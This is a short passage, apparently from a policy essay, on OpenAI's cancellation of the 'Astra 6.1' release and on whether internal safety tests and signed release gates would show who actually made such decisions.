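There is also no public sign that OpenAI's leadership opposed the cancellation. Altman had joined other industry leaders that month in calling for slower AI development. The public evidence would look much the same whether the safety team could have overruled Altman or he simply agreed with it. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for a "seemingly unilateral" decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it.

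The case supports having good internal tests, since key holders can refuse a model for a specific reason only if someone has found one. It provides much less evidence about what happens when an executive wants to ignore the results. A release gate would have recorded who refused to sign and when, so an investigator could have checked whether the refusals came before or after the chief executive's decision.
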